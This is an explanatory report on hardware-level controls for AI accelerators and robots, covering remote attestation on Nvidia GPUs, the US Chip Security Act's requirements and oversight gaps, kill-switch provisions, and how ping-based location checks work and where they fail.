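# State-mandated on-device controls in AI accelerators and robots: accountability and transparency

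## What on-device controls are and how to judge their accountability

An on-device control is a function in a device's hardware, firmware or built-in software that reports on the device, records what it does, restricts it or stops it. Governments already require such functions in drones, cars and industrial robots, and several proposals would extend them to the chips used to train and run AI models. The device's buyer often cannot see the control, but a regulator, the manufacturer or both may be able to use it. Such a control is accountable if outsiders can find out what it does and can make the people who ordered or operate it answer for mistakes and abuse.

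### Why governments care where AI chips go

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and data centres install them by the thousand. The American company Nvidia designs the best known, including the H100 and H200. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains the practical reasons chips appeal to governments as a point of control. A large training run needs a building and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Sellers can refuse to ship chips. And one can count the operations a chip performs, which is hardly possible with ideas or data.

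The United States has used this leverage since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricts sales of the most powerful chips to China and some other countries. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, describes the aim as a geopolitical and technological advantage. In January 2026 BIS dropped its presumption against licences for H200 exports to China and began to judge applications case by case, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Only the low end of that range rests on indictments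 and press investigations; the rest is inference about undetected smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, identifies three things a regulator would want to check, namely the chip's location, its user and its use. Export rules are written as if someone can check these things after the sale, but as Ansari points out, the rules provide no way to do so, which is why there is interest in chips that can report this information themselves.

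### How a chip identifies itself from a distance

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device's hardware. It is stored in the device, and the maker can usually update it. Many modern chips have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with firmware that carries an approved signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approval normally comes from the chip's vendor. A root of trust, a protected part of the chip beneath the firmware, holds a secret key and confirms the chip's identity and firmware.

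Remote attestation builds on both. The device sends a distant party a signed message that proves which device it is and what firmware it runs. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls the party that examines the message the verifier. A regulator could act as the verifier or rely on someone else's verdict. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on an Nvidia H100. Simplified, it runs as follows.

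1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into tiny fuses on the chip. Only one security engine inside the chip can read the key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also issues a certificate that ties the key to a genuine Nvidia product.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes. From the fingerprint and the fused secret it derives a second key, which it will use for signing.
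3. The verifier sends a challenge: a random number that nobody could have predicted. A reply that contains this number cannot be a recording of an older one.
4. The chip returns a report with 64 records, which hold fingerprints of its firmware and configuration, and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia, asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has lost its validity, and compares the fingerprints with a list of correct values, again from Nvidia.

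Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a page of technical documentation, lists what a result contains: the driver version, the firmware version, whether the random number matched, and a "success" or "fail" for the fingerprints. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time. That limit no longer applies, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems of several newer GPUs that also encrypt the links between them.

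A valid signature therefore proves that the reply came from a chip whose key Nvidia certified, that the chip produced it after the challenge, and that the firmware matches a version on Nvidia's list. It does not prove that the firmware is harmless. If an official release contained a backdoor, meaning an undisclosed way into a device that bypasses its normal access controls, every chip with that release would pass the check, because the correct values would describe the firmware with the backdoor in it. Birkholz and colleagues state that the verifier's confidence rests on the manufacturer, and that an attacker who compromised the factory process for installing keys could forge the evidence. Nvidia states in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, that it both endorses the devices and supplies the correct values. A matching fingerprint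 also doesn't reveal where the chip is. To check location, a verifier needs additional evidence, such as how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

### Report, record, restrict, stop

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and groups them by their purpose for the regulator: monitoring, verification and enforcement. What a control does to the device matters more to the device's owner and to anyone worried about abuse.

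| Effect | Example in an AI chip | Example in a robot or vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets a customer verify a chip's identity and location | A drone broadcasts its identity and position in flight |
| Record | Proposed firmware saves snapshots of an AI model at intervals during training | A car's data recorder keeps the speed and braking from the seconds around a crash |
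| Restrict | A proposed licensing scheme cuts a GPU to 1% of its performance when the licence expires | Geofencing, software that limits a device in certain places, keeps a drone away from an airport |
| Stop | Proposed circuits halt the chip when its authorised allowance of computation runs out | An emergency-stop button halts a robot arm |

The controls in the robot column are products on the market, but most of those in the chip column exist only as designs. Ansari rates on-chip computation meters and off-switches as still needing research and development. The popular term "kill switch" covers everything in the bottom row, which obscures who can stop the device. Someone has to be near a robot arm to press its stop button, but an official on another continent could stop a chip that has a licence-based switch by declining to renew the licence.

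A single device can also have more than one of these effects. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require chips to stop working unless they attest to their location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a guarantee processor, a second chip sealed in with the AI chip. An owner could use it just to support claims about where the chip is or how much computation a training run used. With different firmware, the same processor could enforce limits on both. Anyone assessing such a device has to consider what a firmware update could make it do, as well as what it does now.

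### Who ordered it, and four questions to ask

Laws, licences and company policies can each put a control into a device, but they leave very different records. US rules require most drones to broadcast their identity. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) described the bill in mid-November as still under negotiation in Congress. A statute has a published text, and people it affects can usually challenge it in court.

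A licence condition binds the company that wants the licence, and the company and the government may settle it in private. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes one such negotiation. US officials were willing to let the Chinese company ByteDance buy H200 chips, but Nvidia had not accepted their terms, which included a duty to check customers. The public learned of these terms from one unnamed person. A licence condition could also require an on-device control such as a location check, though the duty to check customers was not one.

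Companies also add controls without a formal order. In December 2025 Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described location software that Nvidia planned to offer as an optional update. Tom's Hardware noted that it would also meet political demands in the United States to curb smuggling. Nvidia moved from an option to a requirement on 30 November 2026, when it announced that "neocloud" providers outside the United States (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that BIS can audit where the chips are. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) reported that the announcement came shortly before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face Congress. A customer who objects to such a requirement appears to have a dispute with a supplier and no government decision to appeal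 against.

Four questions make these cases comparable.

- Who ordered the control? The answer may be a legislature, an agency, a company, or a company that expects an agency to act if it does not.
- Who can inspect its design? For the H100's security system, mostly Nvidia. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, conference talks and intercepted messages between components. They found 1,042 control fields that still returned data to the host machine with the protection switched on, and no public document that explains what those fields do.
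- Who can read or trigger it? Attestation alone discloses a good deal about a device and potentially its users, as Birkholz and colleagues warn. The power to disable chips from afar is more contentious still. Ansari considers the main obstacle political, since many states would refuse to give one foreign authority that leverage, and mentions proposals that several governments should have to agree first.
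- Who can contest its use? Checks go wrong. Nvidia's own diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in a GPU, after which the GPU works normally. Older driver versions do not recognise the repair, however, and the GPU then fails attestation. Nvidia published an advisory to explain that such a failure is no sign of a security breach. If a regulator treated every failed check as evidence of tampering, the owner of a repaired chip would need somebody to appeal to, and would need access to the technical facts.

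### What can be open and what can be secret

At least five things about a control can be open or secret, and they vary independently. Yet people often argue about whether a control is "transparent" as though the answer were yes or no.

The most basic fact to disclose about a control is that it exists. Reason (2025), citing Reuters, reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some chip shipments, and the recipients were not supposed to know they were there. The next thing to disclose is the rule behind the control, such as which countries are off limits or what result triggers an investigation. The design and code may be open even where the rule is not. Private signing keys have to stay secret to be of any use, but who holds them and under what safeguards can be disclosed. The last item is the record of use, which covers who ran which checks on whom and what happened as a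 result.

A control can be open in some respects and secret in others, as Nvidia's attestation service shows. Nvidia has published the source code of nvTrust, its attestation toolkit, and an IETF wiki page gives the address where anyone can look up the correct values for its products. According to its privacy notice, Nvidia also collects the internet address of whoever uses the look-up service and the unique identity of the GPU. An outsider can thus study part of the code without knowing who has checked which chips. A drone's maker, by contrast, may keep the firmware entirely closed, while anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the identity the drone broadcasts.

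The main argument for secrecy is that disclosure helps evaders. A smuggler who knows when checks happen and what discrepancy triggers an inspection can plan around both. Baker and colleagues argue that, under an international agreement, the more a party knows about the tests of AI systems, the easier it becomes to pass them while breaking the rules. Birkholz and colleagues likewise advise care over the confidentiality of the verifier's policies, and even of the correct values, which Nvidia has chosen to publish.

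However, a design that outsiders cannot test may hide faults or abuse. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the content of certain commands between the processor and the GPU but left most of the accompanying data readable, so an attacker who controlled the host machine could follow the traffic and perhaps reorder or repeat commands. They reported this to Nvidia. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. The hardware security academics they interviewed thought chip companies rarely invited leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Baker and colleagues also accept that monitoring devices could conceal functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose simple, open-source designs that all parties vet, along with physical scans to confirm that the device matches the design.

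The arguments for publishing flaws and for keeping them secret conflict directly when the flaw is in a chip's hardware. Makers can fix some firmware with an update, but they usually cannot repair hardware after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. If a researcher publishes a hardware flaw, evaders can exploit it for as long as the chips remain in service. If the maker keeps it secret, regulators and owners continue to rely on a check that somebody may already have broken.

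## The Chip Security Act: what it would require and who could check it

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether smugglers have diverted an exported AI chip. It leaves most of the choice of method to the Secretary of Commerce. Some chip owners might have to admit inspectors to their data centres, and others might have to run software that answers timed signals. Others might notice no change, because an American cloud company would vouch for the chips.

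On 9 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. Its backers had attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) both report that the bill includes the Act. Techkoll reported that the House Rules Committee would take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The president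 would then have to sign it.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) connects the bill's momentum to a scandal. It reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The plan to use the defence bill predates the December hearings. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that several sources expected the Act to be in the Senate's version.

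*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the fullest guide to the Act's contents. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered it in late June for the House's own defence bill. Negotiators may have changed the wording since, as they did with the MATCH Act, a companion measure on chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiated version of the MATCH Act was softer than the original.

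### From tracking chips to detecting diversion

Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with seven cosponsors. The eight sponsors listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) include four members of each party. As introduced, the bill would have required chip makers to build location verification technology into chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Two months later, a rewrite was in circulation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is a marked-up text that shows the old and new wording side by side (an "ANS" is an amendment that replaces a whole bill). The table follows the main provisions from there to June 2026.

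| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Time limit for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Methods on the list | No list | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | The same four, with more companies able to vouch for chips |
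| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report | Licence holders must report | Commerce may require reports |
| Stronger mechanisms later on | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By then the bill's central duty had moved from location to diversion. The committee's text, as quoted by Rehman, required mechanisms that reveal illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June amendment, Commerce would instead have to require such mechanisms only to the extent consistent with the recommendations in its own report to Congress. Cautious recommendations from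 the department would therefore limit what it has to require.

Some descriptions of the Act do not reflect these changes. In the House Select Committee on China's statement *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*, its chairman, John Moolenaar, said the bill would "require location verification". That was accurate for the bill he had cosponsored in May 2025, but under the June text a location check is one option among several.

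The change from checking a chip's location to checking for diversion could benefit lawful owners. Knowing that a chip is somewhere in Europe is enough to establish that it isn't in China, so a check for diversion can collect much less data than one designed to find the building the chip is in. However, a separate clause of the June amendment lets BIS keep a record of every covered chip's location, so any gain in privacy depends on how BIS uses that power.

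### Which chips and which checks

The June amendment defines covered products by export control classification numbers, the codes that BIS uses to sort goods for licensing. The main ones are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Commerce would have to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. The definition excludes central processors, most network switches, and powerful gaming cards that their makers don't market for data centres. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States or to companies that only manufacture chips to another company's design.

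The duty arises when someone exports a chip, moves it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The Act would do little about the chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates were equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s (median estimate).

A "chip security mechanism" can consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The June text names four kinds.

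- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Somebody visits and counts the chips, which need no new function for this.
- Periodic attestations by a company that all its chips are accounted for. These are statements by people, and have nothing to do with remote attestation. The company can be American, the subsidiary of an American company, or any other that the Secretary finds reliable.
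- Ping-based location verification through a "trusted landmark server", a computer at a known place that times the chip's signed reply.
- Any other mechanism or combination that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

Commerce could satisfy the Act with audits and company statements alone, without mandating any on-device control. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud provider in Germany might only have to sign a statement, while a local provider in Malaysia had to run location software on every chip. The amendment mentions diversion risk, national security and foreign policy as grounds for such differences, and the foreign policy ground gives the Secretary considerable discretion.

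Owners could deceive auditors. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, points out that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman compares this unfavourably with nuclear inspections. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An auditor who counts boxes and reads labels might well have passed that warehouse. An electronic check that relies on a secret key inside each chip would be harder to fool in this way, because a dummy server has no key to sign with.

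Company attestations depend on the company's honesty and record-keeping. Under the June amendment, American companies and their subsidiaries must certify, in a way that someone can verify, that they keep continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Read literally, this condition does not cover the other companies that the Secretary may find reliable, for which the only safeguard is the Secretary's judgement. The July 2025 draft had no such category. The gap may be a drafting slip, because the new category was added to a sentence written for American companies.

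The text does not specify who would run the landmark servers used for pings or who would decide whether a server is trusted, and those choices determine who sees the results.

### The timetable

The clock starts when the Act becomes law.

- After 210 days, Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms that it plans to propose, with an analysis of cost and a plan for introducing them.
- After 270 days, it publishes proposed regulations.
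- After one year, it issues the final rule.
- After two years, and then annually for three more, it assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed and reports the results.
- Within two years of completing such an assessment, it may require the stronger mechanisms.

If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the final rule would be due in December 2027, and the first stronger mechanisms could arrive as late as the end of 2030. Rehman considers this far too slow given how fast AI is moving, though Commerce could act before these deadlines.

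Parts of the timetable leave fairly little time for public scrutiny. Commerce would have 95 days between the proposed and final regulations, during which the public would have to read the proposal and respond, and officials would have to consider the responses and revise the rule.

The Act's central duty also requires the mechanisms to use techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. A chip maker could argue that this means Commerce cannot require a technique that became practical six months later, even if Commerce had not yet written the final rule. Commerce could add such a technique through the later assessments, but that would take longer.

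### What BIS would know about each chip

The most intrusive power in the June amendment is easy to overlook because it comes under "enforcement authority", after several pages of requirements for the mechanisms themselves. BIS, acting for the Secretary, could verify the ownership and location of any covered chip abroad in whatever way the Secretary thinks appropriate. It could also record each chip's location and current end-user, and require information for this record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips. Under the July 2025 draft, it could have required this information only from people who held a licence or other authorisation.

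A complete record would show where a large part of the world's AI computing capacity is and who uses it. Investigators could use it to trace a chip found in a Chinese data centre to its last known owner, and to identify buyers whose chips repeatedly go missing. The record would also interest foreign intelligence services and the commercial rivals of anyone listed in it. The amendment does not require BIS to delete entries after any set period, and it gives chip owners no right to see or correct them.

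The provision on failed checks is now optional for Commerce, but it would cover more cases. The July 2025 draft required licence holders to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may" include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. If Commerce adopts that duty, a chip going offline would be enough to require a report, because the mechanism would have failed to confirm this.

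Many such failures will be innocent, as when the repaired GPUs fail attestation because of an old driver. Under the June text, the rule would have to take into account a reasonable time for people to verify or repair the mechanism before they report. After that time, the exporter would report the failure to the government, and the chip's owner would have no set procedure for telling BIS that the check was wrong.

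### The kill-switch clause

The June version of the Act does not explicitly forbid kill switches and geofencing, though some supporters have claimed that it does. The relevant clause says that "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, and gives a kill switch and geofencing as examples.

This is a rule of construction, meaning an instruction on how to interpret the rest of the law. It prevents the Act from being read as an order to impose a kill switch, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one. A prohibition would need other wording, such as "the Secretary may not require".

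The Act could still lead to a kill switch in at least two ways. One is through the assessments of stronger mechanisms, which must examine any method that the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing the unauthorised use of chips. A function that disables a stolen chip is arguably such a method. The Secretary "may" then require the mechanisms that the assessment identifies. The clause only rules out reading the Act itself as requiring a kill switch, and here the Secretary would be choosing to require one. A court might take the clause as evidence of what Congress intended and stop the Secretary, but the wording does not compel that result.

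The other way is through export licensing, which does not depend on the Act. Item five on the same list preserves the government's other enforcement powers under export control law, and BIS already decides which chip exports to license and on what terms. It could try to require, as a condition of a licence, that a chip stop working outside an approved country, subject to whatever limits existing law places on such conditions. The private talks over the ByteDance sale suggest that the public might never hear of such a requirement.

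The supporters' best evidence is the history of the text. The wording that the July 2025 draft set out to amend would have had Commerce study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, as well as ways to verify what chips are computing. The June amendment includes neither item. A Secretary who imposed a kill switch under the Act would have to explain why Congress had removed even the study of one. This is a respectable argument about intent, and it makes a kill switch under the Act less likely, but it offers no protection against one imposed as a licence condition.

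The wording on security has become weaker. In July 2025 the clause covered mechanisms that "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but by June 2026 it covered only those that "meaningfully undermine" it, and the amendment doesn't define "meaningfully". Under a similar item on the list, nothing directs the Secretary to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. This also leaves the Secretary free to choose one, although that is improbable in the first round because techniques must be feasible at enactment.

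### Who could inspect the design, see the results or go to court

The Act would require Commerce to consult companies in the supply chain, academics and research centres, and experts in hardware security, cybersecurity and privacy, both before it recommends mechanisms and while it writes the rule. Commerce must also ask for public comments on how companies should share information securely, and propose how the rules can work in countries with strict data privacy laws. The Act does not name foreign data-centre operators among those to consult, although their chips and customers would be in the record. They might qualify as part of the supply chain.

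The June amendment does not require the maker of a mechanism to publish its code or submit it to an independent laboratory. The Act's security analysis also comes late. Commerce must study whether mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities, how easily someone could tamper with them and what it would cost to defeat them at scale, but only in its assessment of stronger mechanisms, which is due two years after enactment. The initial report, which determines what chips must have after one year, has to cover effectiveness, feasibility and cost. An explicit duty to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity also applies only to the stronger mechanisms. If the first mechanism had a serious flaw, the study meant to find it might not be due until a year after the mechanism became compulsory.

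Commerce's reports would go to the Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs, and House Energy and Commerce committees. The reports must be unclassified but may carry a classified annex. There are good reasons to classify some details, such as which methods smugglers have learned to defeat, but the annex could also hold the error rate of the checks or an embarrassing weakness, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it did. The amendment does not require Commerce to publish the unclassified part, and BIS would have no duty to state how many checks failed each year or how many of those failures were mistakes.

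A short but consequential clause near the end of the Chip Security Act applies sections 1761(h) and 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, to the new rules.

Section 1761(h) exempts from the Freedom of Information Act information that BIS obtains through licence applications, reporting requirements and enforcement, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This exemption would cover the record of chips and the reports of failed checks, so a journalist who asked for them would probably get nothing, as would a researcher who wanted to count false alarms. The chairman or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can still request the information, but the committee may not pass on confidential material unless its full membership decides that withholding it harms the national interest.

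Section 1762 exempts export controls from two parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. One requires most US agencies to publish draft rules and consider comments, and the other lets people harmed by a rule ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or unlawful. The Chip Security Act partly makes up for the first exemption by requiring Commerce to propose regulations and consult the public, but it does not restore court review. If Commerce consulted only a few large companies, "in a manner determined appropriate by the Secretary", as the amendment allows, those left out would have no ordinary way to challenge the rule in court. They could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or gone entirely beyond its powers, but that is much harder to prove than that a rule is unreasonable. A company facing a civil fine has more protection, since the 2018 law entitles it to a hearing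 before the government can impose the penalty.

An American exporter accused of a violation gets a hearing, but the foreign owner of a chip that failed a check might lose future supplies because a seller or an official had become suspicious, and would have no decision to challenge.

Waivers would receive somewhat closer supervision. The Secretary could suspend any requirement of the Act after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. The Secretary would also have to send the three committees a written notice with a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand, up from seven days in the July 2025 draft. That would give Congress time to hold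 a hearing, but the committees could not veto the waiver, and the amendment does not require the notice to be public.

### What the budget estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (1 May 2026) estimates that, under the committee's version, BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. They would finalise the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress.

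Ten people cannot monitor all exported AI chips by themselves, and the estimate doesn't list foreign inspections among their tasks. In practice, the companies would have to run the checks, and BIS would act on what they reported. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on the quality of the companies' evidence and on BIS's ability to question it.

The estimate also puts the Act's burden on private companies below $214 million a year, the threshold at which a federal mandate counts as large. The estimate excludes the cost of the mechanisms, including what Nvidia would spend on software and what its customers would spend on audits and downtime. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence and have no right to expect one, so the budget rules do not treat a new licensing requirement as a mandate. The Congressional Budget Office counted only the duty of people without a licence to hand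 over information, which it expects them to have readily available. The office also expects the Act to lead to more licence refusals.

### The arguments in Congress and from industry

The case for the Act starts with chip smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said, "If we're going to export advanced AI chips, we need confidence" that they don't reach the Chinese military. American Compass, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument in support of a letter to congressional leaders, which said the Chinese Communist Party actively exploits gaps in the export rules. The prosecutions and Epoch AI's estimates support the premise that chips are being smuggled.

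The Act's benefit is less certain. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), a campaign group's endorsement, says the measures would "detect and prevent smuggling". The June amendment is about detection. A chip that has reached a smuggler's data centre would keep working after failing a check, and the smuggler could disconnect it from the internet so that it can't be pinged. A failed check would still reveal that a particular customer's chips had gone missing, and BIS could refuse that customer's next order. This could strongly deter a company that wants more chips every year, but only weakly deter a shell company that places a single order and disappears.

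Supporters have also tried to offer the industry something in return. The July 2025 draft suggested that chips with security mechanisms could justify looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text would require Commerce to tell Congress whether it recommends such changes, but not to make them, so chip makers would have to meet the requirement with no guarantee of looser controls.

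Industry's influence on the text is plausible but hard to document. Rehman assumes that pressure from companies, mainly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, lengthened the deadlines, but offers no evidence beyond the change itself. The revisions do address complaints that a chip maker might be expected to raise. One is that redesigning a chip takes years; nothing in the June amendment directs Commerce to require physical changes for location checks. Another is that tracking could drive customers to foreign suppliers; Commerce must now assess foreign competition annually and can waive the rules. A third is that companies might already know where their chips are; the text now lets them say so instead of installing anything.

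Each concession makes enforcement harder. A rule that avoids hardware changes has to rely on the keys and firmware that chips already contain, including any flaws in them. A company that vouches for its own chips has a commercial interest in the result. The competition argument deserves the most weight, because a buyer who can get a comparable chip without tracking has good reason to choose it. But it was a stronger objection to the 2025 bill, which had a 180-day deadline. The June version lets Commerce exempt low-risk customers from anything more burdensome than a signed statement. Nvidia's own decision in November 2026 to make its location software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies also weakens any claim that such checks are commercially impossible.

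The security objection is harder to answer. Any mandatory reporting function gives attackers one more thing to break into, and every covered chip of the same model might share the same weakness. The amendment calls for a study of new vulnerabilities. Much of the objection could be answered if an outside laboratory carried out that study before the first mandate.

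## Location checks by signal delay: how they work and who would run them

Ping-based location verification is the only method named in the Chip Security Act that needs the chip to take part. A landmark server times the chip's signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Most of the practical difficulties arise because a slow reply proves very little.

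### From a signed reply to a distance

A check runs as follows.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, so that the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in remote attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
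5. The server repeats the measurement and keeps the shortest time, which contains the least accidental delay.

The formula in step 4 is d ≤ v·t/2, where d is the distance between the server and the chip, t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed. The time is halved because the signal travels out and back.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the value used for v, the signal speed. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in fibre-optic cable. The fibre figure gives a tighter limit on distance and suits most internet traffic, but radio and satellite links carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed, so a signal that used them could travel farther than that limit. The vacuum figure gives a limit that holds whatever equipment the signal passed through.

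Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away, or 400 km if the signal travelled by fibre all the way. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would need at least 17 milliseconds at the vacuum speed of light, or 26 by fibre. The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen. The nearest place in China where anyone would build a data centre is probably the southern tip of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away. The chip isn't there either, because a reply would need about 13 milliseconds.

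The same reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia also lie within 600 km. An owner who had moved the chip without permission to a data centre just across the strait would pass the check. That may not matter to a regulator who only wants to know whether chips have gone to China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS study, treats this as a separate problem, and an easier one than finding a chip that could be anywhere. It says delay-based methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and other circumstances, and still considers them good enough to enforce export controls.

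The allowable delay is shorter near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a landmark server in Hanoi could rule out China only if the chip replied within about a millisecond. Measurements from several servers help, because each delay places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining distances in this way, but notes that estimating each distance from a delay is a technical problem.

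### Why a slow reply is inconclusive

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so added delay can only increase the chip's maximum possible distance. If the Singapore server waits 40 milliseconds, that limit grows to 6,000 km, a radius that includes Malaysia and nearly all of China.

Detours and queues can delay internet traffic even when the chip is nearby. *AI Compute Governance* illustrates the effect of routing with pings sent from one place in British Columbia in September 2024. Pings to Amazon's cloud came back several times faster than pings to Microsoft's, and the Microsoft delay was long enough for the server to have been across the Pacific. The chip also takes time to compute its signature, and each millisecond adds 150 km to its maximum possible distance from the server. The server could subtract a standard allowance for this time, but a chip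 that signed faster than the allowance would then look closer than it was.

IAPS warned in 2026 that unusually fast private lines could make a chip seem to be somewhere it isn't. This can happen when a system estimates distance from typical internet delays, because a faster line than usual makes the estimate too low. The rule that nobody can make a chip look nearer still holds if the limit is calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum, although that limit is looser and so gives more inconclusive results.

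The regulator has to decide how to treat an inconclusive result. If it counts as a failure, honest owners with poor connections will be reported to BIS, as could happen under the optional reporting duty in the June version of the Act. If it counts as harmless, a smuggler can evade the check by slowing the replies. The regulator could instead give owners a set period to produce a single fast reply, and send an inspector if they can't. Congestion can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so one fast reply outweighs any number of slow ones. An owner who can demand another test, from a different server if necessary, can therefore easily answer a false alarm.

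### What tests have shown

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The summary adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the company's compulsory tool uses signal delay, along with other data, to check whether chips are where they should be.

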